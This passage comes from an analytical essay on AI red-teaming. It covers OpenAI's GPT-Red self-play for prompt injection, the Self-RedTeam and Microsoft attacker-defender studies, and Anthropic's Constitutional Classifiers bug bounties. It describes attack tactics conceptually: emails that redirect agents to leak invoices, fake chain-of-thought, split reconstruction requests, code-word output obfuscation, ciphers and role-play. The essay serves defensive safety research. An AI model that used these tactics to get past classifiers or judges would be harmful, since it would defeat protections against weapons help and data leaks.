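In practice, the attacker also has to find a rare successful prompt before it can be rewarded for it, and 10,000 attempts have only about a 10% chance of including one. Partial credit helps because if a judge gives a few points for a near miss, the attacker can approach a successful prompt in steps.

### One round of self-play

An attack that works today may stop working once the trained model has learned to resist it. *Self-play* keeps the search going by training an attacker and a defender against each other. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to add up last month's invoices, which are in the user's email. In the version that OpenAI used for GPT-Red, a round would go roughly like this:

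1. The training system picks the task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to send the invoices to a stranger. It also picks the one place where the attacker may insert text, here a single email.
2. The attacker drafts the email, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender did, and revises the draft. Only the final version counts.
3. Automatic checks reject an attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
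4. The defender carries on with its task and reads the finished email.
5. A program or a judge model scores the result. The attacker earns a reward if the agent sends the invoices. The defender earns one if it ignores the planted instruction and still adds up the invoices.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and another round begins.

The defender has to finish its task because it could otherwise win every round by doing nothing. As it learns to resist one kind of attack, that kind stops earning rewards and the attacker has to look for another. In smaller experiments, OpenAI found that training against attackers that kept learning made defenders more robust than training against fixed ones, even when the fixed attackers could test and revise their drafts.

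### GPT-Red and its relatives

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and practised against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models. GPT-Red then wrote attacks that OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6. Because OpenAI developed both the attacker and the trained model, this case shows what search can achieve when the generator is related to the trained model.

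The most useful comparison is between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model whose weights it started from. Both tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, with the same tools and three runs each. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked. Ten scenarios is a small test, but given the shared starting weights, the difference must come from GPT-Red's extra training.

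An early version of GPT-Red also found a new class of attack that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model. These attacks appeared only late in training, after simpler ones, as one would expect if the attacker rarely or never wrote them at the start. Humans could find them too, since another research group discovered the same class at about the same time.

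OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Part of this lead comes from testing attacks on the target. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could test. OpenAI cautions that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

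### How much safer did the trained model become?

GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the contest's dataset, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people wrote those attacks in late 2025 against older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's harder tests used attacks and settings that it had kept out of training. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. The training carried over to attacks that GPT-5.6 had never seen. The model resisted 89% of the attacks in the best test, but nearly half still worked in the worst.

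GPT-Red's fresh attacks succeeded much less often. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates between 2.94% and 3.77% for the three GPT-5.6 models on indirect attacks, which arrive in material such as an email or web page. These rates are per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 54% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios and so real attempts aren't independent.

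OpenAI has continued to use the method with its next generation of models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in 20 attempts would fall from 54% to about 4%.

These figures can't reveal attacks that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI's jailbreak tests partly make up for this. Half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker that had written none of the training data, and Astra also did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers quite different from those used in training. But these attackers also came from OpenAI's own red teaming, so they may well miss some of the same attacks as GPT-Red.

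### One defender or several

Search finds varied attacks only if the attacker gets more reward for variety than for repeating its best attack. In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When OpenAI trained the attacker against a fixed defender, it did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to repeat itself.

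Training the attacker against more models widened its search. In one run, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Some attacks worked on one model but not on others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. If the nine models resist different attacks, no single attack works on all of them, and the attacker gets more reward by adapting. The result fits the twin study of jailbreaks, where models from different pretraining runs had different weak points.

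The developer therefore needs attacks aimed at the model in training, or at a very similar model. Attacks that worked on last year's model may miss some of this year's weaknesses. A varied set of defenders should help, although OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of how much variety each extra defender adds.

### One model on both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method that uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The two sides are as closely related as possible because they have the same weights throughout.

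The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless seed request. It aims to make harmful requests harder to recognise without changing their purpose, and to make harmless ones look suspicious while keeping them harmless. The same model then answers as the defender. In each role, the model reasons privately before it writes. The WildGuard classifier judges whether the prompt and the answer are harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so a defender that refuses everything loses whenever the request is harmless.

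The researchers compared this with training the attacker alone against a fixed defender. GPT-4o sorted the attacks from both methods into 35 tactics.

| Measure | Attacker trained alone | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that used the most common tactic | 86.3% | at most 30% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Original model's perplexity on the attacks | 8.62 | 24.74 |

The effective number is roughly how many equally common tactics would give the same variety. The perplexity figures best address this section's question, because they measure how unlikely the model was to write the attacks before training. Self-play produced prompts that were much less likely by this measure. But odd wording also raises perplexity, so the figures don't prove that the ideas were new. Every attack also started from a request that somebody had supplied.

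Having the model play both attacker and defender wasn't enough to keep the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, the attacks became the least varied of all, even compared with those of the attacker trained alone.

Training against an attacker that changed during training made the model safer in some respects. On jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a public collection, the attack success rate for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. The rate was 50.5% for a comparable model trained on a fixed set of attacks. But the seed requests also came from WildJailbreak, and on a different set of jailbreaks, DAN, the two methods were almost equal, at 10.6% and 10.4%.

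The gap was larger for multi-turn attacks. An outside system that plans an attack over several messages succeeded 76% of the time against the original model and 66% of the time after self-play. Each round of Self-RedTeam consists of one prompt and one answer, so the attacker had never searched longer conversations. A developer who looked only at the single-message results could miss this gap.

### When the attacks all look the same

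In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft also trained an attacker and a defender together, but their attacker's range of attacks narrowed. They used separate models, both from the Qwen2.5 series, and had GPT-4.1 score the results. They first trained the attacker alone, because an untrained attacker lost too easily for the defender to learn much. The two models then took turns training for ten steps each.

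Their attacker drifted towards a few ways of disguising a request, most of which presented it as research for a novel. To see whether they could restore variety, the researchers trained one version with no correction and two that used different methods to keep the attacker's word choice unpredictable. One method raised a measure of differences in meaning from 0.30 to 0.34, but lowered the attack success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The other method changed almost nothing. Even the first method mostly varied the wording and the setting of the story, while the underlying strategy stayed the same.

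Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the attacker's lack of variety to its reward. Their algorithm compares several attempts at the same goal and reinforces those that do better than the rest. Once one disguise works reliably, nothing encourages the attacker to try another, as in the earlier example where a common trick crowds out a rare one. They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies or using a more varied set of defenders.

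The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the controlled test of variety by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, the attacker trained alone against a fixed GPT-4.1, and Self-RedTeam's attacker also lost variety under that kind of training. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report narrowing in joint training, but without a similar controlled comparison. Their attacker had already trained against a fixed model, so its attacks may have narrowed before the defender began to adapt.

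Other differences could matter. Self-RedTeam drew on 26,000 seed requests, half of them harmless, and used a different learning algorithm. Microsoft's harmful goals came from a single benchmark, AdvBench. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Does variety make the trained model safer?

Surprisingly, the model trained against narrow attacks did well. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared attack success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender, using published figures for Self-RedTeam.

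| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| Microsoft, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| Microsoft, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

The comparison is rough because the Self-RedTeam figures come from a third team's tests. Liu and colleagues reported 22.2% for their own 7B model on DAN, which would beat both Microsoft defenders. Still, these results don't suggest that varied attacks alone make a model safer. The strength of the attacks and the quality of the scoring may matter as much as the variety.

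Microsoft's defender improved least on DAN, which the researchers think may be because those jailbreaks looked unlike anything their attacker wrote. A stronger attacker lowered the rate on DAN only from 25.7% to 24.0%, but helped much more on WildJailbreak. We would expect this if a better search explores the same kinds of attack more thoroughly without finding new kinds. The evidence is thin because the main results come from single training runs.

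Testing on other models can also make narrow attacks look better than they are. The team's best multi-turn attacker trained against GPT-4.1 but succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against Phi, Llama and Gemma models. Rates that high probably mean that the attacker has found weaknesses common to many models. Safety data also needs to cover weaknesses specific to the trained model, and attacks on those may transfer badly.

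The same study separates the effect of feedback from the effect of willingness. With one message per attempt, an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B model succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 33.0% of HarmBench's goals. The success rate was 25.5% for a version without refusals and 79.5% for a version trained as an attacker. Starting with a helpful-only model may reduce the attacker's early refusals, but it doesn't teach the attacker how to find weaknesses.

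Neither study shows whether the attacker's model family matters once the attacker gets feedback. The 7B attacker started as the same model as its defender, and the 14B attacker was a larger model from the same series. The larger attacker produced the safer defender, probably because it was more capable. A fair test would add an equally capable attacker from another family, with the same goals, judge and number of attempts.

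### The search can't see past its judge

Self-RedTeam comes with a mathematical guarantee that no prompt leads to an answer scoring below zero at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero. If some prompt led to an answer that scored below zero, the attacker would use it, and the defender would then do better by refusing, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

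The guarantee covers only harms that the judge detects, because the judge determines what scores below zero. Real training may also stop well short of an equilibrium, and the working version of Self-RedTeam adds other rewards to the game.

Those extra rewards could even steer the search away from a harm that the judge misses. For example, the attacker might start from a seed request labelled harmful and write the message from someone who wants a confused parent to sign a bank form. If the defender helps with the wording and WildGuard mistakes the exchange for a tired carer's question, the defender gets the full reward for a harmless answer to a harmless prompt. The attacker loses the round and further points, because it seems to have turned a harmful request into a harmless one. Training then encourages the defender to give harmful help and discourages the attacker from repeating an attack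 that worked. This follows from Self-RedTeam's scoring rules, although Liu and colleagues don't report how often it happens.

A judge can also reward attacks that don't cause real failures. In one of OpenAI's environments, the defender had instructions not to use emojis or symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Errors like this are fairly easy to spot because they appear among the attacker's successes. Harms that a judge misses are harder to spot because they are mixed in with thousands of failed attempts that nobody has a reason to read.

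A better judge helps somewhat. When Liu and colleagues replaced WildGuard with the newer Qwen3Guard, the trained model improved on 8 of 11 safety measures, with an average improvement of about 4% across all 11. This result is little evidence about harms that both judges miss.

Prompt injection avoids much of this problem, which is one reason GPT-Red's results may not carry over to other harms. A program can often check whether an agent revealed a password or sent a file to the wrong address, but it can't as easily check whether advice to a frightened patient was dangerous. For jailbreaks, OpenAI's judge uses a rubric to measure how close an answer is to the most harmful one possible, so a person or model has to know what that answer would contain.

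### New routes to harms already on the list

Search can find new ways to cause a harm, but in all three projects the search was given the harm to aim for. OpenAI gave GPT-Red goals such as leaking private data, running untrusted code and deleting files. When GPT-Red attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, people had chosen its three objectives, which included cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. GPT-Red worked out how to achieve them and succeeded at all three.

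OpenAI has a good way to widen the range of settings. It turns its models' ordinary training tasks into attack scenarios, so new kinds of task add new places to attack. But adding more tasks wouldn't add a harm that is missing from the list of goals.

Rainbow Teaming, an older method that Meta used to test and improve its Llama 3 models, has a similar limit. Samvelyan (2024) describes it in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*. The method sorts prompts by features such as type of risk and style of attack, keeps the best prompt found for each combination, and alters those prompts to fill or improve other combinations. Since one successful trick can fill only some of the combinations, the method prevents the kind of collapse that Microsoft saw. But somebody has to list the risks first, and the method has no category for a risk that nobody listed.

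In the example with 1,000 kinds of harm, a closely related generator left 82 of the trained model's 100 weak kinds uncovered. Suppose the search's goals include 50 of those 82, and the judge recognises 40 of the 50. Even a perfect attacker would then leave 42 kinds uncovered. To reduce that number, the developer would need a longer list of goals and a judge that recognises more kinds of harm. If a related model wrote the extra goals, they could have the same gaps.

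## What do human attackers find that generated data missed?

People might think of harms that a related model would leave out, because people's ideas don't come from the generator's pretraining. A developer can test this by training a system on generated data and then letting people attack it. Anthropic has done this extensively with its Constitutional Classifiers, which it first described in January 2025.

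### Guarding a model with its own relatives

The classifiers are meant to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One checks the user's message, and a second checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can cut it off.

Sharma and colleagues built their training data from a list of rules about what to block and what to allow. A helpful-only model wrote requests covering the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filtered out stray refusals. The team then added variety by translating and paraphrasing the examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it for new attacks.

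Claude models filled almost every role in this system. According to Anthropic, Claude helped generate the data. In the version that people attacked, the classifiers protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet were fine-tuned copies of the same model, and Claude graded the results. If models from one family share blind spots, this system should have had them.

### Two months of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and roughly 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

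Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but nine of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to more than six questions, counting any answer with at least half the harmful detail of a helpful-only model's answer. When answers had to match the helpful-only model's detail, no report contained more than five, and the best participant got six across all their reports. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, and four contained an answer to the hardest.

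In the most successful reports, participants mostly used two tricks. Some reworded a question so innocently that the answer was no longer much use for the harmful purpose. Others asked for very long answers, which were likely to mention enough of the grader's key terms to pass. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the participants had mainly beaten the grader, not the classifiers.

A further test supports that conclusion. The researchers ran a tenth of the participants' prompts on a helpful-only model, and only about 16% got an answer detailed enough to count. That model was not trained to refuse, so the rewording had probably removed the harmful request from most of the prompts. The rate was about 14% for the ordinary safety-trained model and 0.5% for the same model with both classifiers.

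The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A classifier that blocks so much will stop many attacks unlike anything in its training data, so its strong record doesn't show that the data covered the attacks it stopped.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, since a method that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose that focus because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them. In their simplified model, someone using an unguarded system completes each step with probability 0.95. The classifiers lower that to about 0.77, which reduces the chance of completing ten steps from 60% to 7%. The model treats the steps as independent, which they rarely are in real projects. Even if universal jailbreaks are the right measure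 of danger, Willison's point holds for training data, because an attack that works on a single question still reveals a gap.

### A generated test, then a public one

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version of their classifiers to block questions about chemical weapons. They tested it on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, many of which used disguises absent from the training data. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while the refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. No single disguise worked on all ten test questions, which they took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks.

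In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system meant to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from answering eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

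The successful participants used ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and instructions designed to override the system's own. Anthropic points out that participants learned immediately from its automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the answer's instructions.

People found a universal jailbreak within days of a test with generated prompts that had turned up none. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems may have differed, and people could revise their prompts after each failure while the generated prompts were fixed. GPT-Red's results suggest that revising attacks matters a great deal, whether a person or a model writes them. The public challenge is therefore good evidence that a fixed set of generated attacks can make a system look safer than it is, but weaker evidence that people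 had ideas the generator lacked.

### What the second generation changed

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* reports that in May 2025 participants moved on to testing the classifiers guarding Claude Opus 4. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) described two weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers and a new design to fix them.

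The first weakness was to *reconstruction attacks*, in which an attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text, and asks the model to put them together. The second was to *output obfuscation*, in which the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance with code words agreed earlier in the conversation. The output classifier received only the answer, so it couldn't interpret the code words.

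These disguises also worsen the answers the attacker gets. On a set of graduate-level science questions, two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two worried the researchers because an attacker might find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

The main change was an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the answer together with the user's message. To reduce computation, they added a small classifier that screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones for further review. In the final system, a probe of the guarded model's internal activity does this screening, and the probe and a larger classifier together evaluate the flagged exchanges.

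People attacked each version. The table shows how many attacks were high-risk, meaning they got at least half the harmful detail on more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
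| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version, which refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The two-stage version gives a reason for caution, because experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools, even though nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question.

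Most of these counts are too small to rank the versions. At the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier would have produced about four high-risk attacks, and two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The combined results for the three later systems are stronger evidence, with 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. But some of the questions, the rewards and the guarded models also changed between tests.

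### Shared blind spot or faulty design?

Few of the weaknesses that people found look like clear cases of a shared blind spot.

| What people exploited | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Innocent rewording and very long answers | The grader |
| Disguised answers | An output classifier that received only half of the conversation |
| Requests split into pieces | The design, and perhaps too few examples in the training data |
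| Role-play, ciphers and substitute words | Poor coverage of tactics that the researchers already knew about |

If a code word disguises an answer about explosives as a recipe, the output classifier receives the same text as it would for a real recipe. More data, even human-written examples, couldn't have taught it to tell the two apart.

Experiments with the exchange classifier give some support for blaming the design. Cunningham and colleagues used their standard input classifier as the exchange classifier without any special training, so seeing both sides of the conversation seems to have helped without any new kind of data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* likewise attributes part of the original weakness to judging messages and answers separately. But the exchange classifier was also larger than the output classifier it replaced, which may explain some of the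 improvement.

The results for the probe support the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on part of the data used to train the external classifiers, but on human attacks its scores correlated less with the classifiers' scores than the classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one external classifier stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers. Detectors trained on the same generated data can therefore have different weaknesses if they work in different ways, as the theory of coincident failure suggests.

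It is harder to tell whether the tactics from the public challenge exposed a shared blind spot. The 2025 paper's instructions for a chemical-weapons classifier already include warnings about fictional role-play, substitute words and ciphers, so these tactics were not new to the researchers. But a generator told about role-play can still write the same few kinds each time. A classifier trained on that data might handle only those kinds and miss an unusual one, which would be a shared blind spot within a known tactic. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally became more robust as the data included more kinds of disguise.

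Adding the human attacks to the training data might not be enough either. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues tried to train away harmful behaviour using successful attacks, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to code.

None of this testing could reveal a kind of harm that Anthropic's rules had missed. Anthropic supplied the questions, all about weapons the rules already covered, so participants could only look for new ways to get the answers.

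### Estimating what nobody found

When people and a generator attack the same system, the overlap between what they find gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Biologists use the same arithmetic to count fish. They tag some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose generated attacks find n₁ failures, people find n₂, and m failures are on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the generator should have found about the same share of all failures as it did of the people's failures. That share is m/n₂, so the total is about

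N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

With 200 failures found by generated attacks, 100 by people and 80 by both, the generated attacks found 80% of the failures that people found. If they also found 80% of all failures, the total is 250. The two searches found 220 different failures, which leaves about 30 that neither found.

Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. Suppose the system has another 150 failures that neither people nor the generator can find. The counts are still 200, 100 and 80, so the developer can't tell from them that the extra failures exist. The formula still gives a total of 250 failures, with 30 unseen, when the true total is 400, with 180 unseen.

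The same thing happens on a smaller scale when some failures are merely hard for both sides. If p₁ and p₂ are the average shares that the two searches find, and c is the covariance between their chances of finding a given failure, the estimate comes out at roughly

N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c)

If there are 400 failures, and each search finds 200 of them with probability 0.8 and the other 200 with probability 0.1, then each search finds about 180, and both find about 130 of the same ones. The formula estimates a total of 249. The two searches together found 230, so a developer would expect 19 more when 170 actually remain. If people were instead best at finding the failures the generator usually missed, c would be negative and the estimate would be too high.

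A positive covariance seems more likely in practice. Some participants in Anthropic's first test used other language models to develop their attacks. Participants and the generator could also draw on the same published jailbreaks, which would make their searches more alike.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same failure. If only identical prompts count, the two lists may have nothing in common, and the formula would divide by zero. If every use of role-play counts as one failure, almost everything overlaps and the estimate barely exceeds the number of failures already found. A developer would need to group the failures by cause before comparing the lists.

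Because of those limits, the formula's result is best treated as a rough minimum. If 220 failures are known, an estimated total of 250 doesn't show that testing is nearly finished, but an estimate of 2,000 would be a good reason to keep looking. No one seems to have published such an estimate for Constitutional Classifiers, although Anthropic has both the human attacks and the generated ones.

### Crowds, scripts and automated search

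*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compares human and automated prompt injection attacks on AI agents. The human attacks came from a contest with more than 500 participants, and the automated ones came from a search in which a language model repeatedly revised its attacks. The two tests had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios. The search, with up to 800 attempts per scenario, succeeded in 20 of them (69%) and failed in the other nine.

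The number of human attackers could explain much of this difference. Hundreds of people might attack a scenario, while the search ran only once. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. If each run of the search independently had a 69% chance of breaking a scenario, four runs would break about 99% of the scenarios. In practice they would probably break fewer, because several runs would fail on the same hard scenarios.

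Counting broken scenarios also doesn't show whether people used different kinds of attack from the search. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the search's attacks, which used familiar methods such as encodings, other languages and fake system messages. This is consistent with generated attacks recombining known tricks, but it doesn't show that the people in the contest did anything else.

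An automated attacker can also lose variety as it learns. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the spread of an attacker's prompts shrank by 37% to 39% over twelve rounds in three runs, partly because the prompts' length changed. More of the prompts were framed as hypothetical questions. The attacker still succeeded more often than at the start, so a developer who tracked only its success rate would have missed the loss of variety. A crowd of human attackers has some protection against this, because when one person keeps reusing a favourite method, the others can still try different ones.

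*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), from the security company Dreadnode, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 hacking challenges. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. People working by hand were sometimes faster on challenges that called for creativity.

But "automated" here means that a person used software, often a script, for at least some of the attempts. More than half of these cases also included work by hand. People who write scripts may be more skilled, and the researchers counted any session with over 1,000 requests as automated, so skill and persistence could each explain some of the advantage. The result shows that trying many variations quickly is useful, but it is only weak evidence about whether a model would have thought of the attacks.

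### What red teamers are told to look for

People also have blind spots, and the organisers of a red-teaming exercise can add to them. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. Some instructions only asked participants to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk, listed categories of harm or gave worked examples.

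Datasets from past exercises reflect these choices. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) compares well-known collections and finds that they define harm differently. One defines it as whatever human judges marked as the more harmful answer, another as whatever breaks the model's safety rules, and a third uses a fixed list that includes violence, hate and self-harm.

To measure the effect of wording, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises for human attackers, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. They rewrote each set for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried them on five models, including the one that wrote them. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

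| Area of harm | Broad area named | Narrower area named | One specific harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detail helped only with psychological harm, and only at the most specific level. Instructions with worked examples led to more successes (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without), while those with definitions of harm led to fewer (15.1%, compared with 18.7%). These last two results are less certain because the sets of instructions compared also differed in other ways. Changing the area of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack.

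Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of harms an exercise covers is largely a design decision, and that it can't rule out harms it didn't test for. The conclusion is sensible, but their experiment supports it only indirectly. The attackers were models, whereas a person might ignore the instructions or get curious about something else. The experiment also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they uncovered.

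Rewards can narrow attackers' search in much the same way. Anthropic paid its first participants according to how many answers passed the grader, and they became good at getting answers past it. They also earned the full amount for an answer with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack. The selection of participants also involved a related model, Claude 3 Opus, which scored most of the applications for effort, skill and ethics.

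The grader also limited which discoveries could count. Sharma and colleagues built its marking scheme from a helpful-only model's answers, so an answer containing a dangerous method that model never mentioned could have scored badly because it had few of the expected terms. The grader could therefore have missed discoveries that people made outside the model family's range.

In the example with 1,000 kinds of harm, the search's goals left out 32 of the uncovered kinds. Even a skilled human team would miss these if it were given the same goals. A developer could reach them by giving some participants no list of goals and recruiting people for their knowledge of harm rather than of jailbreaks. Someone who investigates the financial abuse of older people would be more likely than a jailbreak expert to think of the message about the bank form, and could also tell the developer if the grader had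 mislabelled it.
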